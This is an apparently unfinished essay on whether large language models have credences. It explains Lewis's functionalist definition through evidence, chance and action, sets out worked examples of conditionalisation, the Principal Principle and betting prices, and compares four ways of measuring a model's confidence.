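# Whether language models have credences, and how to test for them

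## Degrees of belief and the probabilities a language model gives

A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, which is a claim that is either true or false. Philosophers usually write a credence as a number from 0 to 1, where 0 means certainty that the proposition is false and 1 means certainty that it is true. The notion comes from the study of people, where philosophers and economists use it to explain how someone who is unsure weighs evidence and decides what to do. Machine-learning researchers now also apply it to large language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. They can get numbers from a model's statements, such as "I am 90 per cent sure", from how often it repeats an answer, such as 95 times in 100 attempts, or from the bets it accepts and refuses. Researchers often call these numbers the model's confidence. Whether the model has any confidence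 for them to measure depends on what a credence is.

### Belief, credence and chance

Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, gives the example of Amy, who is wondering whether a package has arrived at her house. She is equally confident that it has and that it has not, so her credence that it has arrived is 0.5. Lennertz explains that to have a 50 per cent credence in something just is to be 50 per cent confident of it.

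All-or-nothing belief is coarser than credence. If Amy can only believe, disbelieve or suspend judgment, she suspends judgment. Suppose her credence rises to 0.9 when a neighbour reports a delivery van in the street, then falls to 0.8 when the neighbour admits it might have been a different van. She plausibly believes the package is there both before and after the admission, so all-or-nothing belief can't describe the change. Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* makes the same point about action. His physicist friend believes both that nuclear fusion is a viable energy source and that her brakes work. She stakes her life on the brakes every time she drives to work, but she would not stake it on fusion. Ranking propositions by confidence isn't always enough either. Someone who has one job offer and hopes for a better one from a rival university needs to know how much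 likelier she is than the other candidate to get it, since odds of 51 to 49 and 90 to 10 call for different decisions.

One popular proposal, the Lockean thesis, identifies belief with credence above some threshold. The problem is that a person's beliefs can then contradict one another even when her credences do not. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, a buyer's credence that any given ticket will lose is 0.999999, which passes any threshold short of near-certainty. She therefore believes of each ticket that it will lose, while also believing that one will win.

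Credence also differs from chance, which is a feature of the world and not of anyone's opinion about it. Amy's package has either arrived or not, so the chance that it has is already 0 or 1. Amy knows this, but her credence of 0.5 is still sensible. The philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, describes a walker who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and chooses each turn by a coin toss. Her chance of reaching the centre by noon changes with her position. It is 42 per cent at the start, 26 per cent at 11:30, after she has strayed, and 78 per cent at 11:45. She arrives at 11:49, and the chance is 100 per cent from then on. A friend outside who hears nothing might keep a credence of 0.42 throughout. Credence and chance are still connected, since anyone who is sure that a coin is fair, and has no news of how it fell, should be 50 per cent confident of heads.

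Titelbaum reports that most contemporary theorists treat the number in a credence as a property of the attitude, much as loudness is a property of a sound. On the minority view, the number is part of what is believed, so a credence of 0.5 is a belief that something has a 50 per cent probability. Lennertz defends a version of this view, on which a credence is a thought about how strongly the evidence supports a proposition. When a language model writes "there is a 50 per cent probability that the package has arrived", the number is part of the sentence's content. On the majority view, writing that sentence is not enough to have a credence of 0.5. Titelbaum also answers the objection that people have no numbers in their heads. A gas has a temperature even though its molecules carry no numbers, and numbers can likewise describe people's attitudes well if those attitudes have enough structure.

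For a rational person, most theorists hold, that structure is the structure of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* sets out three axioms:

- No credence is below 0.
- The credence that some possibility or other is the actual one is 1.
- If A and B cannot both be true, the credence in "A or B" is the credence in A plus the credence in B.

The roll of a die, an example in the encyclopedia's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism*, illustrates the axioms. Someone who divides her confidence equally among the six faces has a credence of 1/6 in each. These credences add up to 1, her credence in an even number is 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/2, and her credence that the die does not show six is 5/6. Someone else might have a credence of 1/2 in a six but only 1/3 in an even number. The even numbers are two, four and six, so by the third axiom his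 credence in "two or four" would have to be 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, which the first axiom forbids. His mistake is clear even without the arithmetic, because he is more confident of a six than of an even number, though any six is an even number.

The probability axioms are standards that credences ought to meet. People regularly violate them, and we don't conclude that people lack degrees of confidence, so a language model's violations would not by themselves show that it lacks credences.

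### How a language model produces text

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe a language model as a function. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and its output is a probability for every token in its vocabulary, an estimate of how likely that token is to come next. The computation runs in stages. The model first converts each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of processing blocks then revises these lists again and again in the light of the other tokens in the sequence. A last layer turns the result into one score per token, called a logit, and a formula called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

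pₖ = exp(xₖ/T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ/T)

Here xₖ is the logit of token k, and T is the temperature, a setting that the user chooses. Suppose the only possible tokens are "True" and "False", with logits of 2 and 1. With these logits fixed, "True" gets a probability of about 0.73 at a temperature of 1, 0.88 at 0.5, and 0.62 at 2. Lower temperatures widen the gap between the probabilities of likely and unlikely tokens, and higher ones narrow it.

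To produce text, a program randomly draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the input, and runs the model again. Given "Who directed Fight Club?", the first draw may yield "David" and the next "Fincher". The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If "David" has a probability of 0.9, and "Fincher" has a probability of 0.98 after "David", then "David Fincher" has a probability of 0.882. Many systems draw only from the k most probable tokens, or from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability passes some threshold.

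The model's parameters, which Keeling and Street number in the hundreds of billions, are set by training on internet text. At each step, a training algorithm compares the model's distribution with the token that came next and adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable. The next word after "Paris is the capital of" depends on a fact about the world, so a model that gets good at predicting the next token picks up a great deal of factual knowledge.

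A model fresh from this process continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. To make a chat assistant, developers train it further on examples of good responses, and then adjust it towards responses that human raters or automatic graders score highly. This later training turns the output probabilities from estimates of how a found text continues into the probabilities that a system shaped by those scores will produce each token. Developers can also use such training to change how a model expresses confidence. *ConfTuner* (2025) presents a method that pushes a model to put the most probability on whichever confidence level best matches whether its answer was correct.

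### Four numbers for one proposition

Keeling and Street's example is the proposition that Fincher directed *Fight Club*. Researchers have at least four ways to get a number for this proposition from a model.

The stated probability is the number the model writes when asked for one. For example, a researcher might ask "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?" and record 0.75 if the model answers "75%". Other prompts give the model a list of options. The one in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model a question and its own earlier answer, then asks it to pick, without any reasoning, one of ten phrases from "No chance" (0.0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0).

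To measure answer frequency, the researcher asks the model "Who directed Fight Club?" many times and counts how often it gives each answer. If it answers "David Fincher" in 95 of 100 independent trials, the frequency of that answer is 0.95. If it answers Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, the frequency for Fincher is 0.40.

A researcher can get the token probability without sampling, by giving the model the text "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and reading off the probability that the output layer assigns to "True". Some probability goes to tokens that are neither "True" nor "False", which *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) calls unexpressed mass. The researcher has to decide which spellings to group together and whether to rescale the probability on "True" and "False". A stated probability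 is also made of tokens, so the two methods can be combined. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model begin a confidence score with "0." and then averages over the ten digits that could follow, counting each digit at the midpoint of its range and weighting it by its probability. For example, if the model gave probability 0.6 to the digit 9, 0.3 to 8 and 0.1 to 5, the result would be 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.88.

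The choice-implied probability is inferred from decisions using the standard theory of rational choice, in which an agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a bet wins an amount a if Fincher directed the film and loses an amount b if he did not. Someone with credence p who cares only about the money expects to gain pa − (1 − p)b, which is positive exactly when p is greater than b/(a + b). At odds of 2 to 1, where a is twice b, the threshold is 1/3. A researcher can estimate p by varying the odds and finding where the agent switches from accepting the bet to refusing it.

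Bets are only one way to pose the choice. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, also instruct models to act whenever the probability exceeds 33 per cent, or tell them that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm. For an expected-utility maximiser, both instructions are equivalent to the 2-to-1 bet. We cannot infer the probability from the choice alone in any version, because a choice reflects both beliefs and values. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, warn that any particular assumption about what a language model values is strong and hard to justify.

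The four numbers need not match. The figures below are invented, for a single imaginary model.

| Number | What the researcher does | Result (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | Asks for a percentage | 0.90 |
| Answer frequency | Asks 100 times who directed the film, counts "David Fincher" | 0.98 |
| Token probability | Reads the probability of "True" after the true-or-false prompt | 0.75 |
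| Choice-implied probability | Offers tickets that pay one dollar if Fincher directed the film, finds the highest price the model accepts | 0.60 |

Nothing in how the model works forces these results to agree, because each row uses a different prompt and the model computes a separate distribution for each. The main alternatives to "90" in the first row are other numerals, those to "Fincher" in the second are other directors' names, and the main alternative to "True" in the third is "False".

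A person could produce a similar table. Someone who is 75 per cent confident that it was Fincher, and who wants to be right, will name Fincher all 100 times because he is always her best guess. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same idea in its definitions, where a rational agent gives the most probable answer if only a correct answer counts. If she also dislikes risk, she may refuse to pay more than 60 cents for a ticket that she thinks is worth 75. So disagreement among the numbers does not show that there is no credence behind them. Agreement can also be weak evidence of a credence. When an answer is a single token, and the program samples at a temperature of 1 with no restriction on which tokens it can choose, the answer's frequency must approach its token probability for the same prompt as the number of trials grows. This follows from how sampling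 works, and would be true even of a model with no opinions of any kind.

### Accuracy, usefulness and report

Most research on these numbers is about whether they are calibrated. A set of probabilities is calibrated if about 80 per cent of the claims assigned a probability of 80 per cent are true, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration is a property of the set, so it does not apply to a single number such as the 0.90 for Fincher. A single number does have an accuracy, which is how close it is to 1 if the proposition is true, or to 0 if it is false. Fincher directed *Fight Club*, so the 0.98 is the most accurate number in the table.

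Studies disagree about which kind of number does best overall. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one comparison that favours stated probabilities, another that favours token probabilities on less common questions, and a third that favours agreement among sampled answers over stated confidence. It argues that the kind that does best can change with the method of measurement, even when the answers stay the same.

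A number's usefulness to a user is distinct from its accuracy and calibration. Suppose half the statements in a quiz are true, and a model assigns 50 per cent to every one. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its numbers don't help a user decide which statements to check. Another model might assign 99 per cent to statements that are true 80 per cent of the time and 95 per cent to statements that are true 40 per cent of the time. Its numbers are much too high, but a user can still tell from them which statements are more likely to be true.

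Neither question is about whether the number reports a state of the model. Imagine a program that intercepts each answer, looks up how often the model has been right on similar questions, and prints that percentage next to the answer. The percentages could be calibrated and useful, but they would describe the model's track record, not its confidence in the answer at hand. Conversely, as Yamin and colleagues point out, a decision maker can hold miscalibrated beliefs in good faith, and an overconfident person who says "99 per cent" may be describing her own state of mind exactly. Keeling and Street find the distinction in the engineering literature, where Stephanie Lin and her co-authors observed in 2022 that a model could achieve calibration by imitating a calibrated person. That would be enough for someone who only wants reliable warnings, but honesty requires what the model writes to match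 some state that the writing is about.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* therefore separates a model's credence from the estimators researchers use to measure it, and Smolin and Wilder likewise treat a stated probability as a measurement, good or bad, of a belief. Both assume that there is something to measure. If the imaginary model has a credence about Fincher, some fact about the model must make it 0.90 rather than 0.75 or 0.60. The same fact must explain why it is a credence and not just another number the computation produces. The natural place to look for such a fact is in how credences, in people or in anything else, respond to evidence and to known chances, and how they guide action.

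## Defining credence by its links to evidence, chance and action

People know a lot about what credences do, even if they can't say what credences are made of. A juror who hears strong evidence of guilt becomes more confident that the defendant is guilty. Someone who is sure that a coin is fair is as confident of heads as of tails. A gambler who grows more confident in a horse will accept worse odds on it. David Lewis developed a method for turning this common knowledge into a definition, which says that a credence is whatever state is linked to evidence, chance and action in these ways.

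### Lewis's method

*Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis 1972) introduces the method with a detective story. A detective tells a group of people that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. He says, for example, that Y set a time bomb in the attic at 11:17 and that X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room. His listeners have never heard these names before, so they know only what they can gather from the story. If they then learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, they have to conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard. Each name refers to whoever did what the detective said its bearer did, even though he never defined the names.

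Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, gives the general recipe. For credence it goes as follows.

1. Write down the theory in which the word occurs. For words about the mind, Lewis uses platitudes that everyone knows. A short version might run: "People's credences rise with evidence for a proposition and fall with evidence against it. When they are sure of an outcome's chance and have no news of the result, their credence in the outcome equals the chance. They do whatever their credences and desires together make the best choice."
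2. Separate the words that need defining from the words we already understand. "Credence" and "desire" need defining, and so does "sure", since to be sure of something is to have a credence of 1 in it. "Chance", "cause" and the words for what people see, hear and do are already understood.
3. Replace "credence" with a variable x and "desire" with a variable y, and put "there are" in front: "There are states x and y such that x rises with evidence for a proposition, …, and people do whatever x and y together make the best choice." If T[credence, desire] is the theory, the new sentence is ∃x∃y T[x, y]. Philosophers call it the theory's Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey.
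4. Let "credence" name whatever fills the place of x, and "desire" whatever fills the place of y.

The Ramsey sentence doesn't contain the word "credence", so someone who had never heard the word could understand it. x doesn't have to be a separate state for each proposition. Lewis suggests treating belief as a single relation between people and propositions, much as temperature in centigrade is a relation between objects and numbers. If Amy has a credence of 0.5 that a package has arrived, the relation holds between Amy, that proposition and the number 0.5.

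Philosophers usually call this approach functionalism, and call the pattern of causes and effects that identifies a state its functional role. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis wrote that he did not know whether he was a functionalist, because people disagree about what the term means.

The definition does not mention neurons. Lewis expected physiologists to find the states that fill the role in human beings. He argued that a mental state is, by definition, whatever occupies a certain causal role, so if physiology shows that a neural state occupies that role, the mental state is that neural state. He added in a footnote that different states, neural or otherwise, might occupy the role in different organisms. By the same argument, if engineers found that a pattern of activity in a computer chip occupied the role of credence, that pattern would be a credence.

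Keeling and Street point out that researchers who attribute credences to language models need to assume that different physical materials can realise credences, since they mean the same kind of state that people have. The simplest way to support this assumption is to combine functionalism with computationalism, the view that the relevant functional states are states of a computation. Someone can hold both views about credences and still deny that a computer could feel pain. The two views imply that being made of silicon doesn't rule out having credences, but they don't show that any computer has them.

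No creature fits the theory perfectly, but Lewis allows for near fits. Suppose the detective said 11:17 when the right time was 11:37. His story is then strictly true of nobody, but X is still Plum. For Lewis, a theory's words refer to whatever comes nearest to fitting the theory, provided that one candidate is nearer than all the others and is near enough. He calls the idea of a near fit "hard to analyze, but easy to understand". When nothing comes close, the word refers to nothing, as happened with "phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off.

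For words about the mind, he also requires only that most of the platitudes be true, rather than all of them, so the theory can still be true if a few are false. With only three platitudes A, B and C, the theory would be "A and B, or A and C, or B and C".

### Evidence

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, and asks how those facts settle what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis takes beliefs to come in degrees. One of his six principles, the Principle of Charity, connects beliefs to evidence. In its refined form, it requires some common method of reasoning that would lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. Karl may have false beliefs, as long as we can see how his experience might have led him to them.

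Conditionalisation is the standard exact version of such a method. After learning E and nothing else, a person's new credence in a hypothesis H should be her old credence in H conditional on E:

C_new(H) = C_old(H | E) = C_old(H and E) / C_old(E)

The rule is easier to use in terms of odds, where the odds on H are the credence in H divided by the credence that H is false. Conditionalising multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if H is true than if H is false:

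new odds = old odds × C_old(E | H) / C_old(E | not-H)

Suppose a doctor has a credence of 0.2 that a patient has an infection, which is odds of 1 to 4. She orders a test that is positive for 80 per cent of infected patients and 20 per cent of uninfected ones, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the test is positive, she multiplies her odds by 4 and gets 1 to 1, which is a credence of 0.5. Counting patients gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 such patients, 160 of the 200 with the infection would test positive, and so would 160 of the 800 without it, so half of the positive results would come from infected patients.

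Conditionalisation determines how credences change, but not where they start. A colleague who began with a credence of 0.02 would have odds of 1 to 49 before the test and 4 to 49 after it, a credence of about 0.08. She and the doctor have responded to the result in the same way. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, Lewis assumes that conditionalising is one reasonable way to learn from experience, but leaves open whether it is the only one.

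### Chance

Lewis introduces his rule about chance with a questionnaire. If you are sure that a coin due for a toss at noon has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, he says you should be 50 per cent confident that it will. His answer is the same if you also know that the coin is lopsided, that it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, and that duplicates of it land heads about 90 per cent of the time, as long as you remain sure that the chance this time is 50 per cent. The past tosses are relevant to the next one only as evidence about its chance, and you are already sure of that chance.

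He calls the general rule the Principal Principle. Let C be a reasonable credence function for someone who has not yet learned anything, let X be the proposition that the chance of A at a certain time is x, and let E be any admissible evidence that is compatible with X. Then:

C(A | X and E) = x

Evidence is admissible if it bears on the outcome only through the outcome's chance. Lewis does not fully define admissibility, but he says that facts about history up to the time in question and facts about how chances depend on history are generally admissible. A report of the result is inadmissible, and so is some information about later chances. For example, if the walker in Lewis's labyrinth learned at the entrance that her chance of success would soon drop to 26 per cent, she would know she was about to take some wrong turns.

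Someone who is sure that a coin has a bias of 0.7 towards heads should have a credence of 0.7 that the next toss will land heads, even if the last five tosses all came up tails. Someone who divides her confidence equally between a bias of 0.7 and a bias of 0.3 starts with a credence of 0.5 in heads. Five tails are about 69 times as probable if the bias is 0.3 (0.7⁵ against 0.3⁵), so after seeing them she becomes almost certain that the bias is 0.3, and her credence in heads falls to about 0.31. The five tails are strong evidence for her because she doesn't know the chance.

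Now suppose the coin has landed, and a witness who is right 90 per cent of the time reports tails. The probability that the coin landed heads and the witness is wrong is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and the probability that it landed tails and the witness is right is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The credence in heads should therefore fall to 0.07/(0.07 + 0.27), or about 0.21, even for someone who remains certain that the chance of heads was 0.7 just before the toss.

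Someone who is unsure of the chance should average the possible chances, weighting each by their credence in it. In Lewis's last question, you have a credence of 0.27 that the chance of heads is 50 per cent, 0.22 that it is 35 per cent, and 0.51 that it is 80 per cent. Your credence in heads should be (0.27 × 0.50) + (0.22 × 0.35) + (0.51 × 0.80) = 0.62.

According to *A Subjectivist Theory of Objective Probability*, Lewis and others amended the principle in 1994 to solve the problem of undermining. This problem arises on theories, such as Lewis's own, in which future events help determine present chances. It makes no practical difference to a coin toss.

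Lewis used the Principal Principle to explain chance, and took credence for granted. Anyone who uses it to help define credence has to understand chance in some other way, for example through standard cases such as coins, dice and radioactive atoms. The six principles in *Radical Interpretation* don't mention chance, but the Principal Principle follows naturally from the Principle of Charity, by which we should interpret Karl as believing what he ought to believe. If he is sure that the chance of heads is 0.7 and has no information about how the coin landed, he ought to be 70 per cent confident of heads.

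### Action

Under Lewis's Rationalization Principle, we should interpret Karl as having beliefs and desires that give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis spells this out with decision theory. What Karl does at a given moment should have at least as high an expected utility as anything else he could do then, with his credences serving as the probabilities.

Lewis includes expected utility in a theory built from platitudes, even though most people have never heard of it. He argues that decision theory, without its frills, only sets out systematically what everyone already accepts about belief, desire and choice. People do what they think will get them what they want, and they take bigger risks for something when they are more confident of getting it.

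For the bet on Fincher, the threshold was b/(a + b), where a was the possible win and b the possible loss. Now fix the loss at 1 unit and call the win r. For someone who values each unit equally and has a credence of p that she will win, the bet's expected utility is:

p × r + (1 − p) × (−1) = p(r + 1) − 1

Refusing the bet is worth 0, so accepting it is better when p > 1/(r + 1). The threshold is 1/2 for a bet that wins 1 unit, 1/4 for one that wins 3, and 1/10 for one that wins 9.

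The doctor faces a choice of this form if a drug does three times as much good to an infected patient as it does harm to an uninfected one, which makes her threshold 1/4. Before the test, her credence is 0.2, so prescribing the drug has an expected utility of 0.2 × 4 − 1 = −0.2, and she should not prescribe it. After the positive result, her credence is 0.5, so the expected utility is 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1, and she should prescribe it.

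The calculation depends on how much she values each outcome, which an observer may not know. The observer can avoid this problem by letting her choose between two tickets for the same prize. Ticket A pays if the patient is infected, and ticket B pays if a coin with a known 0.4 chance of landing heads does so. If she wants the prize and doesn't otherwise care about the patient's health or the coin, she should choose B before the test and A after it, however much she values the prize. Harper, Chow and Murray (2012), in *Bayesian chance*, defend a method of this kind, taken from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. They justify it partly by the Principal Principle, since the method only works if her credence that the coin will land heads is 0.4.

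### Why a single state has to do all three jobs

The variable x has to stand for the same thing each time it occurs in the Ramsey sentence. "Some state responds to evidence, matches known chances and guides choices" is a stronger claim than "some state responds to evidence, some state matches known chances, and some state guides choices".

Suppose a hospital has a database that estimates each patient's probability of infection and updates it correctly after every test, a handbook that lists the known chances of various complications, and a machine that dispenses drugs on a fixed schedule. Together they do something like all three jobs of a credence. But a positive test has no effect on who gets the drug, so nothing in the hospital guides treatment the way a doctor's credence does. A doctor who prescribes only after a positive test does so because the result raised her credence that the patient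 is infected, which had been too low for her to prescribe before.

Each link also excludes things that the other links would allow. Without the link to action, a record of the evidence that nobody consults could count as a credence, and without the link to evidence, so could a habit, such as always prescribing the drug on Mondays. The link to chance fixes the numerical scale. An observer can't see what credence the doctor started with, so he can't work out from conditionalisation alone what her credence should be now. But if she is sure that a coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and has no news of the toss, he knows that her credence in heads should be 0.7.

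Economists often hold the view that Keeling and Street call behaviourist, on which a credence is a construct that theorists derive from someone's pattern of choices and need not correspond to anything that causes those choices. On the mentalist view, which Lewis's definition fits, credences are real states that, together with desires, cause behaviour. Such a state could still be spread over millions of neurons in a brain or numbers in a computer, as long as the same state changes when evidence arrives and in turn changes the choice.

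### What a test could refute

The definition yields predictions about any person or machine that has credences. The figures come from the doctor and coin examples.

1. Evidence that is four times as probable if a hypothesis is true multiplies the odds on it by four, wherever they start. A credence of 0.2 becomes 0.5, one of 0.5 becomes 0.8, and one of 0.8 becomes 0.94.
2. Evidence that is equally probable either way changes nothing, and the same pieces of evidence lead to the same credence in whatever order they arrive.
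3. When the subject is sure of a coin's bias, its credence in heads equals the bias. If the bias is 0.6 instead of 0.7, the credence is 0.6 too.
4. A run of tails has no effect on a subject who is sure of the bias, but lowers the credence in heads of a subject who is unsure whether it is 0.7 or 0.3.
5. A reliable report of the result outweighs the known chance.
6. A subject who is unsure which of several chances is the right one has a credence equal to their weighted average, such as 0.62 in Lewis's example.
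7. The subject accepts bets that win r and lose 1 when its credence is above 1/(r + 1), and refuses them when it is below. One number therefore accounts for its choices at all odds.
8. Whatever changes the credence changes the bets to match. The smallest win for which a bet is worth considering is (1 − p)/p. For a bet on infection, the positive test should lower it from 4 to 1. For a bet on heads with the 0.7 coin, it should stay at about 0.43 after five tails, and rise to about 3.9 after the witness reports tails.

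The eighth prediction is the most demanding, because it requires a single state to play all these roles. A subject's statements could satisfy the first six predictions and its actions the seventh, even if the statements and actions were unrelated.

Someone who lowers her credence in heads after five tails may still be following the Principal Principle, because she may have stopped believing what she was told about the coin's bias. Lewis considers the objection that nobody could reasonably stay sure of a chance despite strong contrary evidence. He replies that we can still ask what someone should believe about the outcome if she is unreasonably stubborn about the chance, just as a moral code can forbid robbery and still require that any robbers rob only the rich. An experimenter can't assume that the subject still believes in the bias, and has to check. It is also easy to misjudge which evidence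 is admissible. Meacham (2010) examines two mistakes about the Principal Principle in the philosophical literature and finds that natural lines of thought lead to both.

Passing a test can also mislead, because a subject can calculate a probability without believing it. A student can apply a formula to find that an imaginary patient has a 50 per cent probability of infection, even if she thinks the figures in the exercise are absurd. Tests are more informative when the subject has to respond to evidence, or act on it, without being given the numbers and asked to do the calculation.

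None of the eight predictions is about what the subject says when asked how confident it is. Under Lewis's Manifestation Principle, Karl's beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say, unless he has a reason to deceive or be secretive. But Lewis thinks this principle adds nothing once the others are in place. In his preferred method, we first work out Karl's beliefs and desires, treating his speech like any other behaviour, and only then work out what his words mean. On this approach, a stated probability is evidence of a credence, just as a patient's description of her symptoms is evidence of a disease.

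### Rules, habits and tolerable failures

Lewis's 1972 platitudes describe what people tend to do, while the Principal Principle is a rule for reasonable credences, and people can break it. *Radical Interpretation* combines description with norms. There, something counts as a person's system of beliefs and desires if it more or less conforms to a set of principles, and one of them, Charity, is about what the person ought to believe. So whether a state is a credence is a matter of fact, but that fact depends on whether the state behaves, by and large, as credences should.

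The definition says "by and large" because a credence can break some of the rules. A gambler who knows that a coin is fair may still become more confident of heads after every run of tails. We want to say that his credence in heads is too high, but if credences had to obey the rules exactly, he would have no credence in heads at all. The definition still has to require some obedience, because if a state could break every rule and still be a credence, the definition would exclude nothing.

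Lewis gives no figure for how much failure is too much, and counting failures doesn't settle it, because the result depends on how finely we divide the theory. A subject that ignores known chances altogether still conforms to "most" of the theory if we count links, since it fails one of three, but not if we count predictions, since it fails four of eight (the third to the sixth).

The kind of failure seems to matter more than the number of failures. Suppose the doctor raises her credence only from 0.2 to 0.4 after the positive test. If she now accepts bets on infection that win more than 1.5 times her stake and refuses those that win less, she has a credence of 0.4 and reached it by updating too cautiously. A second doctor says "50 per cent" after the test, as she should, but keeps betting as if the probability were 0.2. Her answer is closer to what the rule requires than the first doctor's,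 but no single number fits both what she says and how she bets. If this happened with every patient and every kind of bet, and she had no reason to hide her opinion, we would doubt that the numbers she states express her credences.

It may be wrong to require perfect obedience to both the Principal Principle and conditionalisation. Wallmann and Williamson (2019) argue that the Principal Principle is in tension with treating a person's conditional degrees of belief as conditional probabilities, as conditionalisation does. If they are right, someone who followed both rules exactly would sometimes be unreasonable by ordinary standards.

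*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for a state inside a language model to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subject matters, and use, which means that the model uses the state to produce its text. Each requirement can be met to a degree, with no cut-off, and the better a state meets them, the more helpful it is to think of it as a belief. For Lewis, a state has to come near enough to fitting the definition to count at all. In practice the two approaches differ only over borderline cases, where Lewis too expects that there may be no fact of the matter.

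A state can even count as a particular belief in an individual in whom it completely fails to play that belief's usual role. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, gives the example of a mass-produced pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. In a normal 58C, a certain hardware state stores the number 6099241494 in register 17. One calculator has a manufacturing defect, so this state lacks its usual effects. Lewis says that the state still stores that number, because of what it does in calculators of that kind. In the same way, Karl could have a belief that does not play its usual role in him, provided that it does so in most of his kind most of the time. Exceptions can't be common, because the state counts as that belief only because of its role in normal cases.

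For a language model, the relevant kind might be all instances of that model, where an instance is the model's weights plus one particular text in its context window. One strange bet in reply to an oddly worded prompt would then count for little, while the same failure across most prompts would count heavily. But the kind might also be a family of models, or language models in general, and the choice could change the verdict on a model that behaves unlike the rest. Lewis admits that his criteria don't always settle which kind a subject belongs to. When the candidate kinds lead to conflicting answers, he says, what the subject believes is to that extent indeterminate.

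## Why credence is hard to identify independently

Defining credence by its links to evidence, chance and action means relying on other notions, such as desire and chance, that are no easier to identify. Many philosophers and economists hoped for a more direct definition. If a credence were simply the price someone puts on a bet, or a number derived mathematically from her choices, an observer could find it without first working out her other mental states.

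### Betting prices

In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", Frank Ramsey described the traditional way to measure a person's belief: offer her a bet and find the lowest odds she will take. Bruno de Finetti built a theory of probability on the same idea in the 1930s. *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference* (Rabinowicz and Eriksson 2014) gives a precise definition. A bet on a proposition A has a price C and pays a stake S if A is true. The bet is fair for someone who is willing either to buy or to sell it at that price. If the ratio C/S is the same for all her fair bets on A, that ratio is her betting rate, and the betting interpretation identifies it with her credence in A. So someone who would either buy or sell, for 75 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if Fincher directed *Fight Club* has a credence of 0.75 that he did.

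This definition gives a reason to obey the probability axioms. A man whose credence is 1/2 that a die will show six but only 1/3 that it will show an even number will buy a dollar ticket on six for 50 cents and sell a dollar ticket on an even number for 33 cents. If the die shows six, the tickets cancel out, and if it shows an odd number, neither pays, so he loses 17 cents either way. If it shows two or four, he loses another dollar. De Finetti proved that anyone whose prices break the axioms will accept some set of bets that is certain to lose money.

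Ramsey thought the betting method was basically sound but inexact. He noticed that extra money isn't always worth the same to a person, that some people like or dislike betting for its own sake, and that the offer of a bet can change someone's opinion. All three became standard objections to identifying credences with betting prices.

Prices in money can misstate a credence when the stakes are large. Suppose a woman has savings of 10,000 dollars, values each doubling of her wealth equally, and is certain that a coin is fair. She will pay at most about 3,820 dollars for a ticket that pays 10,000 dollars on heads, and she will not sell such a ticket for less than about 6,180. No price is therefore fair for her under the definition, and dividing these figures by the stake gives about 0.38 and 0.62, when her credence is 0.5. She would buy or sell a one-dollar ticket at very nearly 50 cents, but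 with so little at stake she may not care enough to think about the price.

Someone whose religion forbids gambling turns down every ticket at every price, so she has no betting rates, but she still takes an umbrella when she thinks it will rain. A keen gambler has the opposite bias and pays more for a ticket than it is worth to him as an investment.

Rabinowicz and Eriksson argue that whether someone would accept a bet depends on the credence she would have once she was offered it, which may differ from the credence she has now. If a stranger offers cheap betting tickets on a horse, his offer may be evidence that he knows the horse is lame. Taking the bet can also change the outcome. A student who is 40 per cent confident of finishing her thesis by June might work much harder if she held a ticket that paid 1,000 dollars if she finished by then. If she is 70 per cent confident that she would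 finish with the ticket, she should be willing to pay up to 700 dollars for it. Her price then matches her confidence that she would finish if she held the ticket, which is a different proposition from the one she is betting on, that she will finish.

A defender of the betting interpretation can reply that the prices a person will bet at reveal her credences when nothing interferes. But to know that nothing interferes, an observer has to know what she wants and how the offer would affect her beliefs, and the definition was supposed to work without that knowledge.

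### One price, two credences

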